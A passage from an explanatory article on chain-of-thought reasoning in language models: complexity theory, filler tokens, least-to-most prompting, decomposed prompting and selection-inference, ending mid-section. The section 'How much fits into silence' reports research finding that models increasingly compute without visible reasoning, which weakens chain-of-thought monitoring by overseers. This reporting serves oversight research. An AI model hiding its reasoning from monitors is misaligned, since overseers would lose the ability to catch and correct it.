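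*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of a chain, peaks and then falls. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker really meant, but on some trick questions about physics it led them to abandon a correct first guess. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), researchers made reasoning models skip the long chain and try several times instead. At least one attempt was right about as often as with full reasoning, or more often, for far fewer tokens. This helps only if there is a way to recognize the right attempt.

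*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. The first, R1-Zero, learned without any human-written reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), fixed rules rewarded it for correct answers, which software could check, and for putting its thinking in the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1's chains easier to read, DeepSeek began its training with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style and added a reward for sticking to one language.

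## Why writing out steps adds computation

Nye and colleagues attributed errors in addition to the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, and since 2023 several groups have formalized that conjecture as theorems. The theorems rely on the difference between steps that can run in parallel and steps that need an earlier result. Each layer computes at every position at once, using only the output of earlier layers, so a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer. A wider network can do more work in parallel, but only more layers let it carry out a longer series of dependent steps in one forward pass.

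### Two hundred shuffles

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second. A list of five digits describes a shuffle by giving the new place of each cup, so 3 1 5 2 4 moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, the cup in place 2 to place 1, and so on. This shuffle moves the ball to place 1. A second shuffle, 4 3 1 5 2, moves it to place 4, and a third, 2 5 1 3 4, moves it to place 3. Following the ball takes one lookup per list, and the result of each lookup determines where to look in the next list.

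Suppose the prompt lists 200 shuffles and each of GPT-3's 96 layers can do one lookup. If the model must answer immediately, its single pass can track the ball through only 96 shuffles. If it writes down the ball's position after every shuffle, it runs 200 passes in sequence, and each needs only one lookup because the previous position is already in the context. Together, the passes contain 19,200 sequential layers, far more than the 200 lookups require.

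Answering directly is less hopeless than this count suggests, because two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle, which the network can work out without knowing where the ball is. It could merge all the shuffles in pairs, in parallel, going from 200 to 100, then 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes eight rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds a round, but the number of layers is fixed, so some sequences are too long for any given network to merge this way. At one round per layer, though, GPT-3's limit would be 2⁹⁶ shuffles, more than any context could hold. Its practical problem on this task would be that training never taught it to merge shuffles.

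Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut, for example finding the output of a large logic circuit in which each gate feeds later ones.

### What the theorems prove

Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when some gates can take a majority vote of their inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how this limit changes with the number of tokens a model writes before answering.

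| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little working memory (about log *n*) |
| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input, and nothing that needs memory beyond a multiple of *n* |
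| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, the class P |

The cups belong in the third row, since a machine that tracks the ball needs only five states, one for each place. The second row may contain nothing new, because Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The first row is the earlier result. The second and third follow from a chain of inclusions, in which CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written tokens:

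$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

The left side means that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. The right side means that it can't solve any problem that needs more memory than the tokens provide plus a small extra amount. The last row also needs a second upper bound, which limits the running time to roughly *t*² + *n*² and so keeps the problems within P.

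These results assume that the numbers inside the network can gain precision as the text gets longer, in proportion to the logarithm of its length. The left-hand inclusion also requires two small changes to the standard design and an idealized attention mechanism that averages evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. The claim that no fixed network can track the cups in a single pass for lists of every length depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. NC¹ is the class of problems that simple two-input gates can solve in a number of layers proportional to log *n*, as in the merging of shuffles.

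Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same conjecture to ordinary math. If the conjecture holds, then for any fixed number of layers, and a width that grows as any fixed power of the input length, there is some length at which no such transformer can directly evaluate every arithmetic expression. But for any length limit, a transformer with only five layers, and a width that doesn't depend on the limit, can write out a correct solution, doing one operation per line and copying down the rest. (They did the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that a finite set of tokens covers every value.) Four layers are enough for systems of linear equations. They describe looping the output back into the input as giving the network an "effective depth" proportional to the length of the solution.

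Real networks store each number in 16 or 32 bits regardless of text length, so *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers with fixed precision. With no written steps, or only a logarithmic number of them, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the part of TC⁰ that can be computed without majority votes. With *T* steps, they can compute whatever a circuit of *T* gates can, as long as the list of numbers representing each token grows with the logarithm of the input length.

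Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. One task, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division, can be done in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three were combining permutations, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating circuits. On these, the models that answered directly needed a very large number of layers or failed, while the models that wrote steps succeeded once they had a few layers.

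### What they leave out

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The experiments test this only in small networks trained on one task at a time. Feng and colleagues found that models trained to write steps did well on inputs longer than those in training, whereas Anil and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did badly at greater lengths. The networks constructed in the proofs also never make a mistake. A model that gets each lookup right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would follow the ball correctly through all 200 shuffles only 13% of the time.

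The theory also doesn't fit the best-known results particularly well. GSM8K problems take at most eight steps, far fewer than the number of layers in GPT-3. One step of arithmetic may use several layers, but depth alone seems unlikely to explain why GPT-3's score tripled with a chain of thought. What the model has learned must also play a part.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman offered an account of this kind in *Why think step by step?* (2023). Training text mostly mentions things together when they are closely related. A biography may say that a novelist was born in Graz, an atlas that Graz is in Austria, and a travel guide that Austrians drive on the right. Probably no text says on which side people drive in the novelist's birthplace, so a model has little to go on if it must answer that directly. But each link is familiar, and writing "Graz" and then "Austria" turns one unfamiliar prediction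 into several familiar ones. For three facts in a row, where *A* bears on *C* only through *B*, the calculation is:

$$P(C \mid A)=\sum_B P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid B)$$

One study tested intermediate steps on artificial data in which each training sample showed only some of the variables in a larger network. The steps improved the model's estimates only when the variables in a sample directly influenced each other.

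On this account, the steps let the model use information it already has, and they can fail if it takes the wrong reasoning path. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points to evidence that models explore few paths and drift towards answers they were already biased to give. If the account is right, writing out steps should also help with general-knowledge questions, but Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain there. Perhaps the models they tested could already connect most of the relevant facts without writing anything.

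### Dots that do some work

In the theorems, a written token records a result. Any token, whatever its content, also gives the network another position at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman isolated this second effect in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by training small transformers to write a row of dots before the answer. The transformers then solved problems that they could not solve when answering directly, such as deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero.

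Dots can help here because the checks don't depend on one another. A list of 12 entries has 220 possible triples, and the network can test different triples at different dots. But the network can't use dots to follow the ball, because each step depends on the one before. Every dot is the same token, so it carries no result into the next pass. Later positions can read the network's internal state at earlier ones, but only from a lower layer to a higher one, so a series of dependent steps still has to fit within the network's layers. Writing out each result lets the next pass start from it, so the network can complete a longer series of dependent steps.

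Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. When the researchers mixed dots with chains whose steps varied from problem to problem, as the steps of ordinary reasoning do, the dots gave no benefit on lists of 12 and 14. One model trained on lists of 10 scored above 95% with dots, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of them, so it probably made little use of them. These results help explain why the row of dots in Wei and colleagues' prompts did not help LaMDA. LaMDA had not been trained to use dots, and word problems consist largely of steps that depend on earlier ones.

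Some recent models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight Chinese models using prompts with five worked examples that contained filler. On a task that required adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On two-step questions about the position of a letter, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, because the network has not yet read the question at those positions.

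### How much fits into silence

A reasoning trace can reveal only part of a model's computation. If a series of dependent steps is longer than the network is deep, the model can continue it only through the tokens it writes, so the text must carry the intermediate results in some form, though perhaps not one a reader would recognize. A shorter series can run entirely inside the network and need not appear in the text. Even in a long trace, each pass through 96 layers ends in a choice among about 50,000 tokens, which records at most 16 bits of information about that pass.

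Until recently, models seemed to do little computation without writing out steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model. It found many of them weakening, some faster than the team had expected. One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve with no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, and the model itself answers almost at once.

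A separate test from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, covered 37 sets of tasks. The prompt told Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and the model used no hidden reasoning. These are some of its scores beside those of an earlier OpenAI model:

| Task, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
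| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The lookups are the same kind of task as the cups, and Astra got every one right, including those with ten links. Counting from 1 to 500 before the answer raised its math score by a further 12 points. Astra remained poor at sudoku and KenKen, where a solver has to make many deductions in order.

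The team's single summary figure, the length of task in human working time at which the model succeeds half the time, is much less reliable. The best guess was 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra did so well on ten of the sets that the raw data implied two and a half hours. The researchers reduced this to 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assuming a score of zero on all of them. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. The direct comparisons are clearer evidence of a change, since Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets.

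OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base model had a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better before further training. Developers work to lower perplexity in every new generation, so models gain this ability as a by-product. A compilation of evidence by the blogger draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), found the same strong correlation.

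Some architecture changes had a similar effect in OpenAI's study. The blog post by draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a text through the same layers several times before producing each token. If so, Astra can take more dependent steps per token than its number of layers suggests, and can follow a longer chain of steps before it has to write any of them out.

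## Least-to-most prompting: listing subproblems, then solving them in order

Chain-of-thought prompts work less well on problems longer than their examples, as PaLM's falling scores on longer names showed. Solving problems harder than any of the examples is called easy-to-hard generalization. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to achieve it without training.

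Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, the model receives a few examples of problems split into easier ones, followed by the new problem, and returns a list of subproblems. In the second, it solves the subproblems in order, with a separate call for each. Each prompt in this stage contains a fixed set of solved examples, the subproblems answered so far with their answers, and the next subproblem. The original problem comes last on the list, so the last call gives the final answer. Zhou and colleagues took the name from educational psychology, where it means a progressive series of prompts that helps a student learn a skill.

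### Building "keg" one letter at a time

In the last-letter task, the correct output for "think, machine, learning" is "keg". Zhou and colleagues used only two examples to show the model how to do this. The first joins the k from "think" and the e from "machine" into "ke". The second adds "learning" to the list. It starts with the earlier result, that "think, machine" gives "ke", then adds the g from "learning" to get "keg".

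A programmer would call the first example a base case, because it solves the smallest problem from scratch. The second is a recursive step, which turns the answer for one list into the answer for a list one word longer. Together they cover lists of any length. For "worm, jackson, widow, car", the calls run as follows:

| Call | Subproblem | Earlier answers in the context | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
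| 1 | Split the list | none | three lists, of two, three and four words |
| 2 | worm, jackson | none | mn |
| 3 | worm, jackson, widow | mn | mnw |
| 4 | worm, jackson, widow, car | mn, mnw | mnwr |

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues wrote a chain-of-thought prompt with the same two lists. Its second example works from scratch, naming k, e and g and then joining all three at once. They tested Codex on 500 random lists of each length:

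| Words in the list | Answer only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

A longer chain-of-thought prompt, with eight examples and 573 tokens, scored 38.4% on 12 words, still below least-to-most prompting. The least-to-most prompt had 123 tokens.

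The failed chains suggest that the model has trouble joining the letters. In all five that Zhou and colleagues printed, it named the last letter of every word correctly and then made a mistake when it joined them. Joining 12 letters at once is harder than joining four, but with least-to-most prompting the model adds one letter at a time to a string it already has, however long the list is.

That step still goes wrong sometimes. In 19 of 20 failures on 12-word lists, the model dropped or added a letter when joining. It made the same mistakes on four-word lists, joining "dte" with "w" to get "dte" and "wsn" with "s" to get "wsnss". If errors are independent, a score of 74.0% over 11 steps means each step succeeds about 97% of the time.

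The least-to-most prompt in this experiment both made the steps smaller and spread them over separate calls. A chain of thought could build up the string one letter at a time within a single call, much as the scratchpads of Nye and colleagues built up a sum. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a chain, so the smaller steps may account for much of the gain.

### Translating commands

In SCAN, a test published in 2018, a system must translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump and then three looks. Ordinary neural networks do badly on a version called the length split, in which the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands.

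Zhou and colleagues wrote 14 examples of how to translate commands and eight of how to split them. They chose the 14 to cover the meaning of every kind of command, so the model only had to combine meanings it had already seen.

The phrase "look around right" means to turn right and look, four times. Given "look around right thrice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice", then translates them in order, using each translation to produce the next. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translation examples but did not split the command into shorter ones. In one failure, the model translated "look around right" as four right turns followed by a single look.

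On the length split, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, chain of thought 16.2% and direct answers 16.7%. Specialized systems had already reached 100%, but they needed more than 15,000 training examples. In all three conditions the model wrote short expressions such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them into the long sequences.

Codex made 13 errors on the whole test set with least-to-most prompting. In six of them, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase containing "around". For "run around right thrice", for example, it correctly worked out four rounds of turning and running, then tripled that to nine instead of 12. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and" and put the actions in the wrong order.

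An older version of Codex scored 60.7%, and some of its mistakes came from its list of subproblems. It split "run around left twice" into "run left" and "run around left twice", leaving out "run around left". It then produced two rounds of turning and running instead of eight.

### Word problems and reading

The gain on GSM8K was much smaller. The prompt had one example, in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more, and the question is how many they have together. The least-to-most version first lists two subquestions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, then answers them. The chain-of-thought version gives the same working without the list. To keep the prompt simple, Zhou and colleagues had the model write the list and the solution in one call, so this comparison measures only the effect of planning first.

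| Steps the problem needs | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

The example takes two steps, and listing subquestions gave a clear improvement only on problems that needed five or more. The advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts, using several examples from the GSM8K training set and separate calls for the two stages. Least-to-most scored 68.0% and chain of thought 68.6%. Most of the test problems were no longer than these examples, so they required little easy-to-hard generalization.

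Zhou and colleagues also found that Codex could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed when they gave it a handwritten decomposition. They acknowledge that a person who has split a math problem into solvable steps has more or less solved it. Unlike splitting a list of words, which is trivial, splitting a word problem requires understanding it, and Codex fell short there.

Questions about a passage of text are often easier to split. On the football questions in DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, least-to-most prompting scored 73.4% and chain of thought 59.6%. One non-football question asks how many cars Buick built between 1904 and 1905. With a chain of thought, the model found the right figures, 37 and 750, but subtracted one from the other. With least-to-most prompting, it found each year's figure as a separate subproblem, then added them to get 787.

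The answers to subquestions can mislead a reader who checks them, as one of the successful examples that Zhou and colleagues published shows. The question was how many years after marrying James Peele his second wife died. The model correctly gave 1580 for the marriage, 1597 for her death, and 17 years as the final answer. But as evidence for both dates it quoted the same sentence, about her job as a nurse and her later marriage to another man, which contains neither date.

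### What a fixed list assumes

Least-to-most prompting requires someone to write examples of how to split each kind of problem. Zhou and colleagues found that their examples for math problems were not enough for a model to split common-sense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Even with suitable examples, the model may skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one, according to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025).

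The method also assumes that the model can list the subproblems before solving any of them. This is true of the last-letter task, where the list depends only on the words. In other problems, the next question depends on the last answer, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) advises against fixing the subproblems in advance for these. The list in least-to-most prompting never changes, and *Reason from Future* (2025) points out that it can be wrong or incomplete because the model wrote it without the intermediate results.

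Finally, each call relies on the answers before it, and no step checks them. In one eight-word list, the model correctly joined the last letters of the first four words as "yett". The fifth word ended in r, but the model wrote "yettar" instead of "yettr". It then added the last three letters correctly and answered "yettarely" instead of "yettrely". A person reading the calls in order could find the step that went wrong.

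The last call also still sees the whole question, so the model may answer it without using the earlier answers.

### Choosing the next question after each answer

Two methods from later in 2022 do not use a fixed list of subproblems. One of them, self-ask, came out of work on the compositionality gap, the proportion of two-part questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts. For example, a model may correctly name the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne) and give John Boyne's birth year (1971), yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author.

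Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), they found that it did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger, because larger models improved faster on single questions than on combined ones. This is a good reason to split questions, since the model already has the facts it needs.

With self-ask, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and then writes another or gives the final answer. Because each follow-up question makes sense by itself, a program can also send it to a search engine and paste the result into the context. The survey reports an improvement over chain of thought of a few percentage points on three sets of questions that require combining facts.

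*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022) further separates writing the subquestions from answering them. One prompt asks for the next simple question, another asks for its answer, and the program repeats this until the model has a final answer. Least-to-most prompting also answers questions one by one, but in successive prompting the model sees each answer before it chooses the next question. Researchers can also train or prompt the model for each job separately, with different examples.

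### A controller that calls specialists

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) organized the calls like a computer program. Using a prompt called the decomposer, the model writes one subquestion at a time and names a handler for it. A handler is usually another prompt with its own examples, but it can also be ordinary software, such as a search tool. A controlling program sends the subquestion to that handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's context, and the model then writes the next subquestion. The decomposer's context therefore contains the whole history, while a handler normally receives only its own examples and the subquestion.

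To take the third letter of each word in a name, the decomposer first sends the name to a handler that splits it into words. It then sends each word to a handler that finds a letter by its position, and finally sends the letters to a handler that joins them. GPT-3 was bad at finding letters by position, so Khot and colleagues split that step between two handlers. One numbers the letters, as in (N, 1), (a, 2), (n, 3), and the other finds the letter with the right number.

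All the examples used names of three words. On names of four and five words, the accuracy of decomposed prompting stayed close to 100%, while that of chain-of-thought prompts dropped noticeably. One of the chain-of-thought prompts spelled out the same small steps in a single chain and did worse than decomposed prompting. Khot and colleagues conclude that separate prompts teach hard subtasks better because all the examples in each prompt can cover one skill. Comparing decomposed prompting with the single-chain prompt isolates the effect of separate prompts better than the last-letter experiment of Zhou and colleagues, because the steps were the same size in both conditions.

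The remaining mistakes happened inside the handlers. For example, when the model was given the numbered letters of "Nancy" and asked for the third, it answered "c" instead of "n". Khot and colleagues could trace such a mistake to one handler and change its prompt without changing the others.

The decomposer can also send part of a problem back to itself. To reverse a list, it splits the list in half, reverses each half in the same way, and joins them in the opposite order. It stops splitting when a piece has about three items, which is short enough for a chain of thought to reverse reliably. The calls form a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to the length. An early version of GPT-3 could not reverse longer lists with a chain of thought, but it did much better this way.

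Khot and colleagues' most impressive-looking result, a gain on math problems, has little to do with splitting up the reasoning. GPT-3's score on a sample of GSM8K rose from 36% to 50.6% when they added one handler, a second call that read the chain of thought and picked out the number. Software usually finds the answer by searching for the words "answer is", but GPT-3 often left them out, so some of the earlier failures happened because the software missed the answer. For example, one chain ended by stating that Parker will need 8 packs of gum, and the software could not read that as an answer.

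### Models that already reason

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap in newer models, using four kinds of two-step questions. These are the proportions of combined questions that each model got wrong although it could answer both parts:

| Developer | Model without extended reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 49% | o4-mini: 18% |
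| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 41% | DeepSeek-R1: 31% |

The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so they had room to split the questions themselves, but the gap did not close. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the two largest.

They also looked inside a small Llama 3 model at questions it had answered correctly. When it was asked for the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director's name was usually not detectable. A prompt that first asks who directed the film may therefore make the model take a step it would not take by itself.

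Making a model work through subproblems can make it do worse. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a question that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when it had to follow a correct, human-approved list of steps. The model did not know the intermediate facts, which suggests that its direct answer came from a shortcut. The steps helped when the model knew each fact but had not combined them, as in another question where its direct answer contained an invented date.

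Meincke and colleagues found that asking reasoning models to think step by step adds little. Neither they nor Khandelwal and Pavlick gave a reasoning model a list of subquestions, so the remaining gap shows only that such a list might help. Splitting questions is still useful when the answers have to come from outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents self-ask as a way to look up evidence for each subquestion. Self-ask works with an ordinary model, whereas some other methods train the model to produce a special token when it needs a search.

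## Selection-inference: limiting what each step can see

In least-to-most prompting, the last call still has the whole question in its context, so the model can ignore the earlier steps. In May 2022, Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind introduced selection-inference, which prevents this by splitting every step of reasoning between two calls. A selection call receives the question and picks a few relevant facts from a supplied list. An inference call receives only those facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them.

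The idea came from tests of DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 logic tasks. The models were fairly good at drawing a single conclusion from a sentence or two. They did badly when a problem took several steps or included irrelevant facts, and even the largest, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance on the multiple-choice tasks. One task included questions such as when Michael Baden-Powell's father died. The models averaged about 14% from memory, 1.5% when the prompt included whole Wikipedia paragraphs, and 36% when it included only the relevant facts. It therefore seemed worth using a separate model call to select the relevant facts first.

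### Three steps to "Fiona is white"

One puzzle in their prompts has three rules and one fact. Anyone red is nice, anyone kind and red is white, and anyone nice is kind. Fiona is red. The question is whether it follows that Fiona is not white. Selection-inference would solve the puzzle in three steps:

| Step | The selection call picks | The inference call writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone red is nice. Fiona is red. | Fiona is nice. |
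| 2 | Anyone nice is kind. Fiona is nice. | Fiona is kind. |
| 3 | Anyone kind and red is white. Fiona is kind. Fiona is red. | Fiona is white. |

After each step, an ordinary program adds the new fact to the list, so the next selection call can pick "Fiona is nice" just like any original fact. Each call's prompt also includes worked examples of its task. The prompt for the inference call in step 3 does not include the question of whether Fiona is white. The call's conclusion contradicts the statement in the question, so the answer is "false". Later work on language model cascades expressed the same loop as a probabilistic program.

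Creswell and colleagues call a reasoning trace causal if each step depends on the one before and the answer depends on the steps. An explanation that a model writes after or alongside its answer is not causal. They consider chain of thought a grey area because the model writes the chain before the answer but is not required to use it.

### Scoring facts instead of writing them

The simplest way to make a selection is to let the model write it. When Creswell and colleagues tried this, the model often made up facts, and a made-up fact can support any answer. They therefore had the model score every statement on the list and took the one with the highest score. For a statement with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the score is the log-probability that the model would write it next, given the prompt and the selection so far, *x*:

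$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i \mid x,\, t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

The program adds the highest-scoring statement to the selection and scores the list again to find the next one. By step 3 of Fiona's puzzle, the list has six statements and the selection needs three, which takes at least 18 scores. The program can still select irrelevant statements, but only ones on the list. In a faster version, the researchers fine-tuned the model to write only labels such as "sent 4", and software replaced each label with its sentence.

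### Results on ten tasks

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten of the 50 tasks. Five came from bAbI, a set of short puzzles about things like which animal is afraid of which, and five from ProofWriter, which has puzzles like Fiona's that take up to five steps. These are the average scores with five examples in each prompt:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
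| Direct answer | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-inference | 58.75% | not tested |

The small model with selection-inference beat a model 40 times its size, but its 2.94% score without selection-inference makes the improvement look larger than it was. That score counted only exact answers the model wrote itself. When it only had to choose among the possible answers, the small model got 57.31% without any steps, almost as much as selection-inference got by writing the answers. The comparison with chain of thought is more useful, since those prompts contained the same reasoning in one piece.

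The scoring on ProofWriter was also lenient. The program output "true" if one of the model's inferences matched the statement in the question, and "false" otherwise. A trace that never reached a relevant conclusion therefore counted as correct whenever the statement was false.

On ProofWriter, selection-inference was clearly ahead on the shortest problems, but its lead shrank as the proofs got longer. Selection was the main difficulty. When Creswell and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for selection and inference, the inference model was over 99% accurate after 300 training steps. The selection model was still less accurate after 40,000 steps, because the first selection in a long proof requires planning. Fine-tuning raised the average ProofWriter score from 57.93% to 78.95%.

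### Connected and valid traces

Three months later Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, defined what a good trace is. Each step *k* has a selection *s*ₖ, which is a set of statements, and an inference *i*ₖ, which is one statement. If *C* is the list supplied with the question, a trace is connected when every selected statement comes from that list or from an earlier inference:

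$$\text{for every } k \text{ and every } q \in s_k:\quad q \in C \ \text{ or }\ q=i_j \text{ for some } j<k$$

A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection. Fiona's trace meets both conditions. It would not be connected if step 1 had used "Fiona is kind", which was not on the list and had not yet been inferred.

A connected trace can be invalid, as an example in the first paper shows. One rule states that if Erin is smart and rough, then she is white. The selection model picked this rule and the facts that Erin is green and rough, but no fact that she is smart. The inference model still output the conclusion that she is white. The conclusion is true because another rule makes all rough things white, and the trace went on to the right answer.

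Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful when its computations mirror these definitions. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "faithful" because it also requires sound logic. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats faithfulness and validity as separate questions, since a model may actually rely on invalid reasoning.

### When to stop and which step to keep

The first version ran for a fixed number of steps and took the last inference as the answer. Creswell and Shanahan added a halter, a model that determines when to stop. After each step, the halter takes the question and the latest inference and predicts whether the question can be answered. If it can, the halter gets a second prompt containing the inference and the answer options, but not the question, and picks the option that best matches the inference. Otherwise, the program runs another step, up to a set limit, after which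 it answers "Unknown".

One question is how best to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The list includes the facts that runways are pathways for airplanes and that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways rises. After two steps, the model infers that congestion falls as the number of runways rises, and the halter picks "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

The halter can err when it matches an inference to an answer option. On EntailmentBankQA, a set of grade-school science questions with supplied facts, it chose the right option only 88.8% of the time even when it had a perfect proof. For example, given that heat makes an ice cube melt, it chose "The ice cube's melting point decreases" over "The ice cubes gain energy".

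The second addition was a search over possible traces. The selection model can pick different facts each time it runs, so one problem can lead to many traces. A value function, another fine-tuned model, estimates the probability that the latest step is correct and on the shortest route to the answer. To train it on bad steps, Creswell and Shanahan replaced a needed fact with a random one and let the inference model draw a conclusion.

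A beam search then extends several traces in parallel. It generates several possible first steps, keeps those with the highest value-function scores, extends each in several ways, and again keeps the best, until every remaining trace has halted. On ProofWriter, the search raised accuracy from 78.3% to 88.1% across all depths, and from 38.4% to 63.4% on problems that take five steps.

The value function was less reliable than these gains suggest. Of the five ProofWriter traces it rated lowest, four matched the reference proof step by step. Since the search only compares traces for the same problem, a poor ranking across problems may do little harm.

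### Taking away the facts

A system that relies on its trace should fail when it doesn't have the facts it needs. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on the science questions by swapping the list of facts for one from a different question. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules and deleted the facts, which made a valid proof impossible.

"Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models" compares selection-inference (with the halter but no search) with two models of the same size that see the question throughout. One writes a whole proof and then the answer. The other is EntailmentWriter, an earlier system for writing proofs, extended to give an answer.

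| Test | Selection-inference | Proof, then answer | EntailmentWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, right facts | 72.4% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Science questions, wrong facts | 9.4% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| ProofWriter, complete list | 78.3% | 65.4% | 53.5% |
| ProofWriter, rules only | 29.5% | 61.2% | 53.4% |

The two baselines did almost as well on ProofWriter without the facts as with them, so they were very probably not using their proofs. The science result is weaker evidence because both baselines scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Selection-inference scored below chance because, unlike the baselines, it could answer "Unknown".

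The rules-only test also reveals a leak in selection-inference. It answered "Unknown" on 69.7% of the problems and gave an answer on the other 30.3%. Nearly all of those answers were right (29.5% of all problems), although no valid proof existed and guessing would have got only half of them right. The selection model receives the question, so it may have picked a rule whose conclusion matched, and the inference model may have stated that conclusion without checking that the rule applied.

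They also counted how often the models used facts that were not on the list. When the list for a science question included irrelevant facts, the model that writes a proof and then an answer made up facts on 60% of problems, while selection-inference did so on none. When the list had only relevant facts, the rates were 10% and 1%. On ProofWriter, the baselines almost never made up facts.

### What the restriction guarantees

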